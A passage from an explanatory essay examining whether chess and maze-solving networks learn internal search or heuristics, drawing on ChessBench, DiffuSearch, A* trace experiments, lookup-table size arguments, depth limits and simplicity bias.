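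A difference in circuit size is also weaker evidence of different algorithms than a difference in method. Tracking odd and even takes one bit of memory. One network might hold that bit in two units and another in four, yet both could update it the same way after each digit. In Marr's terms, the networks could differ only in implementation. The Clock and the Pizza involve different steps, so they are better evidence about algorithms, even though they come from fewer networks.

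The clearest example from He and colleagues is a pair of networks they designed rather than trained. Each has four noisy units. In one network, every unit reads the other three, so signals can loop back. The other is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it. The researchers chose the noise so that, two steps after an input, both networks produce each output with exactly the same probability. Setting the input and reading the output at that moment therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 1, however many trials are run. Recording one internal unit makes it possible to tell the networks apart. It takes about 17 trials on average to reach odds of 20 to 1, so each trial multiplies the odds by roughly 1.2. Recording all four units takes about four trials.

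Recording a network's internal activity doesn't always distinguish the candidates, though. He and colleagues also studied a four-unit network with one unit left unrecorded. Versions with very different connection strengths produced identical recordings, so more trials could not separate them. In a five-unit example with two hidden units, setting one hidden unit by hand once separated two versions that observation alone could not. The equal-likelihood argument applies to any measurement, internal or external, on which the candidates agree.

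The form of a claim also affects how hard it is to establish. Showing that some small set of heads is enough requires finding only one set that works, which took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim in seven larger language models. He and colleagues had to rule out every pair of heads to show that no pair is enough, which took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions. Pylyshyn noticed the same asymmetry with intermediate states, and it applies to claims about search. One well-tested example could show that a network sometimes uses a future position to choose its move, but failing to find an example is much weaker evidence that it never does.

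### Targets with only one right answer

Someone might object that the problem is the choice of target. If the target leaves several outputs equally good, training can settle on any of them. Perhaps a target with a unique optimum, where exactly one set of outputs achieves the lowest possible loss, would leave the network no freedom.

Such targets exist. Suppose that in a certain position a teacher plays one move 70% of the time and another 30%. If a network gives the first move a probability of *p* and the second 1 − *p*, its average loss is

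−0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*),

which has its minimum at *p* = 0.7 and nowhere else. Bayesian prediction supplies a more ambitious version. Once the prior probabilities and the data are fixed, the laws of probability allow only one answer to a question about what comes next, known as the exact posterior prediction.

Coin tosses are a good test of the objection. If every possible bias of the coin is equally likely at the start, the exact probability of heads on the next toss after *h* heads in *n* tosses is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so seven heads in ten tosses give 8/12. One program can get this number by averaging over every possible bias, weighting each by how probable it makes the observed tosses. A second program counts the heads and applies the formula. A third looks up the answer in a table of 231 entries, one for each combination of *h* and *n* up to 20 tosses, and answers 1/2 for anything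 longer.

If training uses sequences of up to 20 tosses, all three programs reach the unique optimum, but only the first compares hypotheses. After 30 heads in 30 tosses, the correct answer is 31/32, but the table still gives 1/2. The posterior for 30 tosses is unique, as it is for 10, but training included no sequences that long. Most heaps in the counter-taking game also have a unique right answer, and that answer did not show which program was playing.

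A target with a unique optimum removes one kind of freedom, because it names a single move even where several are equally good. From a heap of 20, for example, every move loses, so a target that accepted any of them would leave the move to be determined by the network's own criterion. If a network were known to reach the optimum on every possible input, its steps would also matter much less for predicting its answers. Training can't establish this, because it measures the loss only on the inputs it uses and in practice stops short of the minimum even there. With an average loss just 0.001 above the minimum, a network might be slightly off everywhere, or it might be nearly perfect on most inputs and have an extra loss of 5 on one in every 5,000, which would mean giving the right answer less than 1% of the probability it should have.

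## Whether richer training targets settle more

A training target can also include more of what the teacher computed before choosing a move. ChessBench has a value for every legal move, Leela's training games include how often the search visited each one, and other datasets contain future positions or a log of the whole search. Each addition rules out programs that get the move right but the added information wrong. Only a log contains the steps of the search, and even then a network may be able to output those steps without computing them as the teacher did.

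In the counter-taking game, a program that relies on division by four can match each of these targets. The labels below are for a heap of five.

| Target | Label for a heap of five | Another program that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Best move | Take 1 | Divide by 4 and take the remainder |
| Values of all moves | Take 1: +1; take 2: −1; take 3: −1 | Score a move +1 if it leaves a multiple of 4, and −1 if not |
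| Visit shares | For instance 90%, 5% and 5% | Score the moves in the same way, then turn the scores into shares with a formula |
| Future states | 4, then 3, then 0 | Apply the remainder rule to each heap in turn |
| Search trace | Every position that minimax evaluates, in order, with its score | List the same positions in the same order, but get each score by dividing by 4 |

The plain remainder rule fits only the first target, because it does not score the moves it rejects. With a small change, it fits each of the others. Chess has no known formula of this kind, so it is harder to say which algorithms the richer labels rule out there.

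### Best moves and values

A best-move label carries little information, at most about five bits when there are about 30 legal moves. When several moves tied for best, Ruoss and colleagues picked one arbitrarily. Even so, these labels rule out any candidate algorithm that ignores how the pieces move. A network trained only on best moves chose a legal move in 99.5% of test positions, although it could have chosen any of 1,968 moves.

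Matching a value for every legal move is harder than matching only the best move. A lookup table would need about 29 entries for each position instead of one, and a heuristic would have to grade the bad moves as well as find the good one. But a heuristic that counts material and checks king safety can grade any move, so training on values does not rule out heuristics as a class.

Ruoss and colleagues compared three training targets using networks of 9 million parameters. In the first comparison, all the labels came from the same million games. In the second, each network received 40 million labels. The ratings are relative to the network trained to predict the best move.

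| Target | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's move | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 83.3% | 63.0% | +492 | +252 |
| Value of the position | 77.5% | 58.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best move | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

Move values do better in the first three columns of numbers partly because a million games yield 1.6 billion of them, compared with about 55 million position values or best moves. With equal numbers of labels, the two kinds of value tie, and best moves still trail by about 250 points. Ruoss and colleagues think this is mainly because a best-move label discards everything the teacher computed for the other moves. They suspect that a target with probabilities for all the moves would close most of the gap, but they did not test this.

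The networks also play in different ways, which could explain part of the gap. A program that plays from position values runs the network on the position after each legal move. This is a one-move search outside the network, and it would happen even if the network were a lookup table. The best-move network plays without this step, which can raise a rating considerably. In the ChessBench tournament, Leela's network rated 2292 when it played from its policy output and 2418 when a program used its value output to search one move ahead. For AlphaZero's network, the two ratings were 1777 and 1992. The two outputs are trained on different labels, so the step may not account for the whole difference between the ratings, but it makes the 250-point gap poor evidence that training on values leads a network to search.

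Predicting move values is harder than predicting position values, because the network receives the current position and a move, and must account for the move's effects. It might construct the next position internally, or it might use features such as which piece the move captures. Either method is consistent with the tie between networks trained on move values and those trained on position values.

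Richer labels don't always produce a stronger player, either. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared the same three targets with much less data. With 100,000 games, the best-move network rated 1467 and the position-value network 1078, even though the position-value network had an extra step of look-ahead. Ruoss and colleagues also found no benefit from putting more search behind each label. When they gave Stockfish half a second per move instead of a twentieth of a second, the share of puzzles the network solved went from 84.0% to 83.3%.

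### Visit counts

Leela's policy labels come from the search process itself. At each position in its tree, the search next visits the move with the highest

*Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*)).

Here *Q*(*a*) is the average result predicted so far for move *a*, *P*(*a*) is the move's prior, *N*(*a*) is its number of visits, and *N* is the total number of visits to all moves from that position. The constant *c* sets how much the search explores. A move with a high prior keeps getting visits even after another move looks better, until its visit count is high enough to offset its prior.

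When the search ends, the visit shares become the label, and the loss extends the earlier 70–30 example to all the moves:

−Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*),

where π(*a*) is the share of visits and *p*(*a*) is the network's probability. The loss becomes very large if the network gives almost no probability to a move that the search visited often, so the network learns to spread its probability over several moves wherever the search did.

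Suppose there are two moves with priors of 0.8 and 0.2, but the second is slightly better, with an expected score of 0.6 against 0.5. If these scores stay fixed and *c* is 1, the worse move receives about 55 of the first 100 visits. After 400 visits, the better move has received about 262 and the worse move about 138. The label therefore depends on the priors and the length of the search, as well as on how good the moves are. A candidate that computes only the best move, or even the exact value of every move, will not reproduce it.

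A network can approximate the search's visit counts without searching. The search always visits the move with the higher total, which keeps the two moves' totals nearly equal, so solving one equation gives the approximate counts. In a real search the scores change as the tree grows, so a network would have to estimate their final values, which it could do with heuristics.

Miłosz and colleagues object that visit shares can mislead a player that does not search, and the example shows how. Given more time, the search would correct itself, but a network that has learned the 55–45 split will play the worse move. In August 2026 they reported an attempt to go beyond imitation. They took the released Chessformer network, which rates 2374 with one forward pass per move, and had it play against itself without search and learn from the results, so it also trained on the positions its own play led to.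 Training took 2,000 steps and about 2 million positions. A penalty discouraged the network from abandoning moves that the original rated highly. Without a penalty of this kind, the network put 99.9% of its probability on a single sequence of opening moves.

The gains were small. The highest-rated version gained 16.6 Elo points, give or take 8.3, and scored 52% in 1,000 games against the original. Another version, with different settings, raised the share of puzzles solved from 93.9% to 94.9%, and of forced mates in four from 77.2% to 81.4%. Miłosz and colleagues warn that the best of many settings partly reflects luck, and they trained each version only once. These results put recent searchless chess at roughly 2390, on a scale where Stockfish, as the ChessBench teacher, rated 2711. (The figures come from separate tournaments, so the comparison is rough.)

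Fine-tuning seems to have reordered familiar moves more than it gave the networks a new ability to calculate. In 71% of the puzzle positions where the original network chose wrongly, the right move was its second choice, and self-play training corrected 29% of these. Training corrected none of the 390 positions where the original network gave the right move a probability below 5%. A control experiment also showed that puzzle scores are a poor measure of the rest of a network's play. After the same number of training steps on puzzle solutions, the network solved 96.8% of new puzzles but had lost 258 Elo points.

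### Future states

Ye and colleagues trained a network called DiffuSearch to predict future moves and positions along with the best move. For each position, the labels contain Stockfish's best move, the position after it, the best reply, the next position, and so on up to the fourth move. During training, the program hides parts of this sequence and the network learns to fill them in. During play, the whole sequence starts out hidden. The network fills it in over 20 rounds and can revise its less confident guesses in later rounds, so choosing a move takes several forward passes.

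DiffuSearch rated much higher than a network of the same size that learned only the best move. The ratings were 1728 and 1075 with 10,000 games, and 1995 and 1467 with 100,000 games. DiffuSearch also beat a best-move network combined with Monte Carlo tree search, which rated 1469 with the larger dataset. But the search relied on the position-value network, which rated only 1078 on its own, so a better evaluator might have changed the result.

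The most informative experiment varied what the future part of the label contained. In every version, the first move was still Stockfish's choice.

| Future in the training labels | Agreement with Stockfish's move |
|---|---|
| None | 22.1% |
| Stockfish's moves, without positions | 15.1% |
| Random moves and random positions | 22.7% |
| Random moves with the positions they lead to | 39.5% |
| Stockfish's moves with the positions they lead to | 41.3% |

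About 90% of the improvement remains when the later moves are random, as long as the positions follow from those moves. Random continuations show how moves change the board, but they contain no information about which line of play is better, so they can hardly teach a network to compare lines. The improvement therefore seems to come mostly from learning the rules of chess, which a search needs but would also help a heuristic.

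This target rules out every candidate that outputs only a move. It also gives some evidence for the first two conditions for search, since the network outputs future positions and its first predicted position is almost always correct. Predictions get worse further ahead. With 10,000 training games, only half of the moves at the fourth step were legal, though more data improved this considerably. A network could also make these predictions by storing common continuations, and each label contains only one line of play, with no rejected alternatives. Ye and colleagues call the method implicit search, but one-line look-ahead would fit the labels equally well. They suggest the single line may be why adding Stockfish's values to the labels brought no further gain.

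### Written searches

A *search trace* includes the alternatives the search rejected. In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) taught transformers to write out the steps of A\*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest routes. In a maze, A\* keeps a list of squares it could visit next. It visits the square with the lowest sum of the distance traveled from the start and the estimated distance left. The trace has a "create" line for each time a square joins the list and a "close" line for each time A\* visits one. Each line gives the square's coordinates and the two distances. The final route follows the trace.

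In one version of the experiment, A* broke ties in a fixed way, so each maze had exactly one correct text. The trace-trained networks reproduced this text, often thousands of words and numbers long, without an error for more than 90% of unseen mazes. Networks trained only on the routes did much worse when they had 100,000 training mazes or fewer, even though their outputs were about ten times shorter.

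This target constrains the text far more than the others do. It rules out programs that output only a route and searches that visit the squares in a different order. But it constrains the network only while training continues to use it. Lehnert and colleagues next had a network write several solutions to each training problem, kept those that reached an optimal plan in fewer steps than the original trace, and trained on them. The resulting model, Searchformer, solved 93.7% of unseen puzzles in the box-pushing game Sokoban with up to 26.8% fewer steps than A*. Lehnert and colleagues say that Searchformer no longer imitates A*.

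Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether the content of the trace matters. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 30-by-30 mazes. Some networks learned from 500,000 mazes with correct routes and A* traces. Others learned from the same mazes and routes, but each maze was paired with a different maze's trace. A program then checked every trace the networks wrote and rejected any that contained an illegal step or led to a different route from the one the network gave. A route counted as correct if it reached the goal legally, even if it was not the shortest.

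| Training and test mazes | Training text | Correct routes | Valid traces among correct routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | Routes only | 10.0% | – |
| No loops | Correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| No loops | Swapped traces | 83.3% | 0% |
| Random walls | Correct traces | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Random walls | Swapped traces | 89.1% | 0% |

Swapped traces worked at least as well as correct ones and far better than no traces. The ranking was the same when networks trained on mazes with random walls were tested on cave-like mazes from another generator, where swapped traces gave 95.4% correct routes and correct traces 62.1%. So traces can help a network find routes without describing how to find them. This may be because a longer text gives the network more forward passes before it answers. Swapping a few traces in a correct dataset lowered accuracy, but swapping nearly all of them restored it.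 Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistent form matters more than correct content.

The networks trained on correct traces sometimes reached the right route after an invalid trace, in almost a fifth of cases with random walls. This is weaker evidence than the swapped traces, since a single mistake in thousands of words makes a trace invalid, and a network could use a trace that is nearly right. But small, steady errors don't seem to explain everything. In a separate experiment, a network trained on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 words and numbers followed A* less reliably when the traces were longer. On new mazes with traces in the training range, 87.9% of its correct routes came with valid traces. If mistakes were equally likely at every step, that share should fall to roughly 78% for traces of 4,000 to 4,500, but it fell to 51.8%.

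Further training can also improve a network's answers while making valid traces less common among the correct ones. When Valmeekam and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve the network that had learned correct traces on random walls, its share of correct routes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those correct routes that had valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

### The text and the computation behind it

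A trace could fix an algorithm in two senses. In the first, the network and its text together carry out A*, regardless of what happens inside each forward pass. This requires the network to write each step of A* correctly, read it back and derive the route from it. The swapped-trace networks don't meet these requirements, because a search of one maze can't be used to find a route through another. Networks that learned correct traces might still depend on theirs. Researchers could test this by changing a distance in a half-written trace and seeing whether the later steps and the route change as A* requires. This test applies the fourth condition for search to written evaluations, which are much easier to alter than activations.

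The other sense concerns the computation that produces each word. To write the next "close" line, a network has to name the square with the lowest sum. It could compare every square on the list, keep track of the lowest sum as it writes, or recognize a familiar arrangement of walls. All three can produce the same line, so the equal-loss argument applies again at every word. In the counter-taking game, a program can write a perfect minimax trace, which shows scores passing back from the end of the game, while actually getting every score from division by four.

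The search a network writes out therefore may not reflect what it computes internally. A network that writes a flawless A* search may not search internally at all, because each step of A* is simple and may need little computation in a forward pass. A network trained on swapped traces writes a useless search but still finds the route in most mazes, so it must be using some procedure inside its forward passes that the trace doesn't reveal.

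## What limits on memory and computation rule out

So far, every candidate algorithm has had unlimited memory and time, but a real network has a fixed number of parameters and layers. These limits rule out some algorithms that would give the right answers, because a table may need more storage than the parameters provide and a search may need more consecutive steps than the layers allow.

### The size of a lookup table

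In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Levesque imagines a person in a room who cannot add but has to hand back the sums of lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. The person could use Book A, which has a chapter for every possible first number, a section for every possible second number, and so on, down to a twentieth level that gives the sum. From outside, the person would appear to be adding.

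Book A would need 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, and more usual estimates are around 10⁸⁰, so the book can't exist. A partial version doesn't help, because even with 10²⁰ entries, which Levesque considered the most anyone could build, the chance that it contains a random list is 10⁻¹⁸⁰.

Book B is a pamphlet that contains a table of sums for single digits and four short procedures. The first procedure looks up the sum of two digits in the table. The second runs the first procedure three times to add a digit to a three-digit number. The third runs the second twenty times to add up a column, and the fourth goes through the ten columns from right to left and carries. The person therefore looks up 600 sums in a table of 100 entries, whereas Book A requires one lookup in a table of 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque argues that someone who memorizes Book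 B has learned to add. But he notes that ruling out Book A does not show that everyone who gives correct sums uses something like Book B, since there might be other methods.

The philosopher Ned Block proposed a similar table for conversation, with a sensible reply to anything a judge could type during a one-hour Turing test. He used it to argue that a program without intelligence could pass. McDermott (2013) estimates the table's size in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. Even if the judge is limited to 85 mostly common words per turn, there are about 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs at each turn. With roughly 50 exchanges in an hour, the table needs well over 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ entries.

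There are obvious ways to shrink the table. If the judge gives a name and asks for it later, the table needs a separate branch for every possible name, although the branches differ only in that word. A program could save the name and insert it when needed. McDermott doesn't allow this, because every such trick replaces part of the table with ordinary programming, and a program with enough tricks is no longer the table that Block's argument is about. The claim that a network "just memorizes" has the same weakness. If it refers to a literal table, the table has to fit in the network. If it refers to a table with some added processing, that processing may produce most of the network's behavior.

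McDermott also explains how a program could be turned into a table. Compilers sometimes *unroll* a loop, replacing a repeated instruction with several written-out copies. Unrolling a program that simulates a person for an hour, with a separate branch for every possible input, would eventually produce Block's table. McDermott concludes that the table would have whatever mental states the original program had. Whether or not he is right, a search unrolled into a table uses more storage to reduce running time, and it no longer counts as a search under the four conditions.

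### What a program's length can show

A program's length can therefore be evidence about how it works. Suppose a program for the counter-taking game is 10,000 bits long and plays correctly from 100,000 different heaps. A table with two bits per answer would take 200,000 bits, so the program can't be such a table. We couldn't rule out the table from the answers alone, without a known limit on the program's size. A known limit on the number of states plays a similar role for Moore's machines.

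One gap in the argument is that a table can be compressed. The correct moves in this game repeat the pattern 1, 2, 3, 1, so a program could store those four numbers and an instruction to repeat them. But this compressed table is hard to distinguish from the remainder rule. A bound on table size therefore depends on how much a table can be compressed and still count as a table.

The table also doesn't have to store its inputs. A program can use a *hash function*, a formula that turns each input into a number, and treat that number as the address of an answer. If an input isn't in the table, the program returns whatever is at its address. The storage needed then depends on the number and variety of answers, not on the length of the inputs. The argument also fails when few inputs are possible. If heaps never exceed 20 counters, a small table can cover them all, and no amount of testing would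 require a larger one.

Finally, a program could combine calculation with lookup by dividing the heap size by 4 and looking up the remainder in a four-entry table. Each entry would cover every heap size with that remainder. The length argument rules out only programs that store a separate answer for every input, and it doesn't show which of the other programs is running.

### Could ChessBench fit in its network?

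There are 128 possible slices, so each of ChessBench's 15.3 billion move values and roughly 530 million position values takes up to 7 bits to record. Each best move takes about 5 bits. The comparison below assumes that each of the largest network's 270 million parameters takes up 16 bits, a common format.

| Labels to store | Size |
|---|---|
| All move values | 13.4 GB |
| All position values | 0.46 GB |
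| All best moves | 0.33 GB |
| **Capacity of 270 million parameters** | |
| At 16 bits each | 0.54 GB |
| At 3.6 bits each | 0.12 GB |

The sizes cover only the labels. The move-value files that Ruoss and colleagues released take up 1.2 terabytes because they also contain the positions.

The 3.6 bits come from a 2025 experiment by John Morris and colleagues. They trained transformers of many sizes on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so a network can reproduce them only by memorizing them. The networks stored about 3.6 bits per parameter, however much random data the researchers supplied. These were language models rather than chess networks, but 3.6 bits is probably closer than 16 to what training can achieve.

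A full table of move values is about 25 times too large for the network at 16 bits per parameter, and about 110 times too large at 3.6 bits. Compression would narrow this gap. Ruoss and colleagues report that the values cluster toward 0%, since most legal moves are bad, and that moves in the same position often have similar values. But to fit at 16 bits per parameter, the table would have to average less than 0.3 bits per value. The network's predictions are also approximate, so it doesn't need to store every value exactly. A rough table might fit, but to make it small enough, a compressor would have to use heuristics to predict most of the values from the position.

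The conclusion is less clear for best moves. All of them would fit in the network at 16 bits per parameter, but they would need nearly three times its capacity at 3.6 bits. A mixture could close that gap. Suppose some heuristics choose the teacher's move in 80% of positions. The network then has to store only which positions are exceptions and the right moves for them, which takes about 1.7 bits per position, or 0.11 GB in total. This just fits, with little room left for the heuristics. (The 270M network learned move values, so this calculation applies to a network of the same size trained on best moves.)

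Performance on new positions is more direct evidence. Of the ordinary test positions, 14.7% also appear in the largest training set, mostly because games often begin the same way. Ruoss and colleagues kept them so that the test would reflect real games. One of their smaller networks agreed with Stockfish's choice in 63% of test positions. If it had memorized every repeated position, at least 48 of those percentage points would still come from positions it had never seen. Memorization could explain even less of the performance on puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles, about 133 out of 10,000, start from a training position, and the largest network solved 9,540.

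When Ruoss and colleagues used only 10,000 games, networks with 7 million or more parameters began to overfit, improving on the training data while getting worse on new positions. The 7-million-parameter network had about 2.5 training values per parameter. The largest network had 57, was trained on each value fewer than three times on average, and did not overfit.

The results on new positions rule out a lookup table, as Ruoss and colleagues argue. But a network might instead store typical positions and give a new position the answer stored for the one it most resembles. To do this well, it would have to pick out the resemblances that matter, since moving one piece by one square can turn a winning capture into a blunder. The rules for picking them out would amount to a set of heuristics, and neither the storage figures nor the results on new positions are evidence against a network that uses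 heuristics.

### Can a set of rules cover every situation?

Perhaps heuristics good enough for chess would themselves take up too much space. Researchers had a similar argument in 1989 about robots that react to each situation without planning. In *Universal Planning*, Ginsberg defines a *universal plan* as a function that assigns an action to every possible situation. The robot must be able to take the action immediately, so thinking further doesn't count as an action. By this definition, a policy network that chooses moves in a single forward pass is a universal plan for chess.

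Ginsberg's objection is that there are too many universal plans for most of them to have a compact form. Suppose a robot has *n* sensors that each report yes or no, and *a* actions that it can switch on or off. There are 2ⁿ situations and 2ᵃ combinations of actions, so there are (2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ) possible plans. Now suppose an electronic circuit with *g* two-input gates carries out the plan. There are 16 kinds of gate, and each of the 2*g* + *a* connections can come from any of the *g* gates or *n* sensors. This gives at most

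16ᵍ × (*g* + *n*)²ᵍ⁺ᵃ

circuits. For every plan to have its own circuit, *g* has to grow roughly as fast as 2ⁿ.

With 10 sensors and one action, for example, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ plans, and fewer than one in a trillion can be computed by a circuit with 60 gates. With 20 sensors, nearly all plans need more than 30,000 gates. A chessboard encoded with four bits per square has 256 yes-or-no inputs, and by the same calculation a typical function of those inputs would need more than 10⁷⁰ gates.

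Ginsberg doubts that chess is an exception. A person planning a combination can consider the opponent's most likely replies and work out the others only if they occur, while a universal plan needs an answer to every reply in advance. He also points out that neighboring positions often require very different moves. He accepts approximate universal plans for tasks like walking or playing a video game, but not for tasks where more thought should lead to better performance.

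Chapman (1989) replies in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that the counting argument is about arbitrary functions, not planning in particular. The same argument would show that vision is impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Real tasks have structure, and a system that exploits it can be exponentially smaller.

Chapman illustrates this with the task of stacking lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which Ginsberg had considered hard for a universal plan. With nine blocks there are more than 9! (362,880) arrangements. Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that copies any stack it is shown, and demonstrated it with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements. Blockhead's central circuit has 152 gates. The program keeps a few markers on the image of the scene. It moves one marker to the bottom of the model stack, finds another block with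 the same letter, and puts anything on top of that block on the table. Then it adds the block to the copy, moves the first marker up by one block, and repeats. It never generates a future arrangement of blocks, so it is not searching, but it acts correctly in every arrangement.

The 152 gates don't include Blockhead's visual system, which finds blocks and reads their letters directly from the simulation's data. Blockhead also takes many small steps and remembers where its markers are, while a chess network has to choose a move in one forward pass. Chess also has no known structure as convenient as a stack of blocks. Even so, Chapman's main point is correct. A particular function can have a compact form even though most don't, and Stockfish's clearly does, because a program of ordinary size computes it.

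Stockfish also needs time to search, so later results limit time as well as size. In 1994, Bart Selman showed that some families of planning problems have no reactive plan that is both small and fast, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. A plan counts as small if its size grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Selman's argument encodes hard puzzles as starting situations in a planning problem. If a small, fast plan handled every starting situation of a given size, it would also solve every puzzle of that size. Most complexity theorists believe that no collection of small, fast programs can do this, even with a different program for each size.

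In 1996, Peter Jonsson and Christer Bäckström extended this to universal plans that meet only weak standards of completeness. They also showed that dropping either limit makes the problem trivial, since the plan can be a short program that searches from the current situation if speed doesn't matter, or a lookup table if size doesn't matter.

These worst-case results show that any small, fast plan for such a family must fail somewhere, but a network can have a very low training loss and still fail on positions that almost never occur. They also describe what happens as problems grow, while chess is always played on 64 squares. Ginsberg says that he would not argue against planning for "all the reasonably likely contingencies", which is roughly what the ChessBench network does. The network's strength suggests that he was too pessimistic about approximate plans for chess, although it remains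 much weaker than its teacher.

### Too few steps for a full search

The number of layers in a network limits search more clearly than the total amount of arithmetic in a forward pass does. The largest ChessBench network performs about 21 billion multiplications per forward pass, because it uses most of its parameters once for each of the 79 symbols in its input. But it has just 16 layers, and a layer can't begin until the previous one has finished. A search that examines positions one at a time would therefore use up all the layers after very few positions.

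In the counter-taking game, each added counter multiplies the work of plain minimax by about 1.84, so the 266,079 positions it examines from a heap of 20 become about 4 × 10²⁶ from a heap of 100. Most of these positions are repeats, so a program that stores its results needs to evaluate only 21 heap sizes in the first case and 101 in the second, including the empty heap. The remainder rule needs one division in either case. A small network that plays correctly from 100 counters therefore cannot be running plain minimax, but it could be using either of the other two methods.

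Evaluating 21 heaps takes about 20 consecutive steps if each heap has to wait for the one before it. A network with fewer layers could get the same results by combining steps. Whether a heap is winning depends only on the three next smaller heaps, which have at most eight combinations of wins and losses. One layer could work out what adding a single counter does to each combination. The next could combine two of these steps, and later layers could cover 4, 8, 16 and 32 counters. Similarly, in a simplified transformer that checks whether two points in a graph are connected, *L* layers can handle routes of up to 3ᴸ links.

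Complexity theory places a more general limit on networks with a fixed number of layers. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that circuits in a class called TC⁰ can compute anything such a transformer can, provided that the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only slowly with input length. These circuits also have a fixed number of layers, and their number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Each gate checks whether enough of its inputs are on. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ circuits can't solve some problems that ordinary programs solve quickly, such as deciding whether two points are connected in arbitrarily large graphs.

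In a game with only wins and losses, minimax takes the highest score by checking whether at least one move wins, and the lowest by checking whether every move does. One layer of gates can do the first check and the next layer can do the second, so searching *d* moves ahead needs about *d* layers once the final positions have scores. A fixed number of layers is enough for a shallow tree, but the theory suggests that no fixed number works for trees of every depth.

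The TC⁰ result alone doesn't rule out anything for ordinary chess, because the board has only one size. A circuit with very few layers could play perfectly if it had a separate gate for every possible position, but it would in effect be a lookup table, far too large for any real network. Limits on depth therefore need to be combined with limits on size to rule anything out.

The ChessBench network also has limited working memory. For each of 79 symbols, it passes 1,024 numbers from one layer to the next, or about 1.3 million bits in total at 16 bits per number. At four bits per square, a board takes 256 bits, so the network has room for about 5,000 boards. If each position has 30 legal moves, that is enough for the 900 positions two moves ahead but not the 27,000 three moves ahead. Shorter codes would let the network hold more, but there are 24.3 million positions five moves ahead, so it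 couldn't hold even one bit for each. A search that examines branches in turn needs much less memory but many more consecutive steps, and the network has few.

A selective search takes much less computation. If a network considers only the three most promising moves in each position, there are 243 positions five moves ahead. The network would need good heuristics to choose those moves, and training would have to spread the work across the layers, but the limits on size and depth don't prevent either.

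Experiments with network depth don't show which method the network uses. Ruoss and colleagues trained networks with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. They thought deeper networks might be able to carry out more search steps.

| Layers | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% |
| 4 | 40.5% |
| 8 | 79.5% |
| 16 | 81.3% |
| 32 | 79.5% |

Networks with eight layers did much better than those with two or four, but adding more layers made little difference. A short search might produce this pattern if it needed several layers but no more than eight. Heuristics can also need several layers, for example to find which pieces attack a square, then which defenders are pinned, and then whether a capture is safe. Depth was probably not the only cause of the differences. The deeper networks were also narrower, to keep the number of parameters the same, and the four-layer network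 did worse than the two-layer one.

### Between a table and a full search

Both sides in the 1989 debate recognized options between storing every answer and computing each one. Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, describes universal plans as saving time by storing responses to whole classes of situations. He considers both extremes undesirable but defends using more storage. Ginsberg (1989), in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, distinguishes plans that specify an action for every situation from plans that cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning.

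A network trained on a chess engine's answers produces an output for every position, but it learned from the results of searches the engine had already carried out. It can neither store all those results separately nor repeat the searches in full. It could still use compact rules that work in most positions, memorize common exceptions, and search a few promising moves where the rules are unreliable.

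Limits on memory and computation don't show how much a network relies on heuristics and how much on search. A network with 270 million parameters and 16 layers could implement only heuristics, or combine them with a selective search. Training determines which of the two it learns.

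## Which solutions training tends to find

*Inductive bias* is the tendency of an architecture and training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. People disagree about whether this bias favors search. Some expect training to produce search because a search algorithm is a short program that works in many situations. Others expect heuristics because search takes a lot of computation and a partly formed search algorithm is no use.

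### Search as a short program

Hubinger and colleagues argue that when a task needs a complicated policy, training tends to find a compressed version of it. Search compresses a policy well because the network needs to store only a method for finding good actions, not the action for every situation. Search can also work out what matters in an unfamiliar situation when it arises, so training doesn't have to supply that information in advance.

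The rules of chess and the minimax procedure fit in a few pages of code and together specify perfect play, although no computer could finish the calculation. Perfect chess is therefore simple by the standard of *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. In the counter-taking game, however, the remainder rule is shorter than minimax. A bias toward short programs therefore favors search only where no shorter rule produces the same moves.

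Neural networks seem to favor simple functions. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites evidence that they learn functions of increasing complexity, starting with a linear one, and that many of the possible weight settings produce simple functions. In chess, a linear function of the position is something like a count of material, which is a heuristic, so a network that learns in this order would learn heuristics before search.

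Whether search can catch up may depend on the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a way to compress the training labels. The total cost is

bits to describe the rule + bits to correct its errors on the data.

Suppose a heuristic takes 1,000 bits to describe and needs another half a bit per label to correct its errors, while a search takes 20,000 bits and needs a tenth of a bit per label. The heuristic gives the shorter total description up to 47,500 labels, after which the search does. Marty and colleagues found that, on a partly artificial benchmark, networks switched from simple shortcuts to more complex features in the same order as an ideal compressor would.

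ChessBench has 15.3 billion move values. If a search algorithm reduced the loss by only 0.01 bits per value, it could be up to 153 million bits longer than the heuristics it replaced without increasing the total length of the algorithm and the encoded data. It would have to give better answers than the heuristics to do this, since equal answers have equal loss.

### The cost of searching

A short program can take a very long time to run. Hubinger makes this point in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, where he separates a bias toward short programs from a bias toward fast ones. An Alignment Forum post, *inner search processes are not compute efficient*, gives the extreme example of bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but it needs about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ shuffles on average to sort 20 different numbers.

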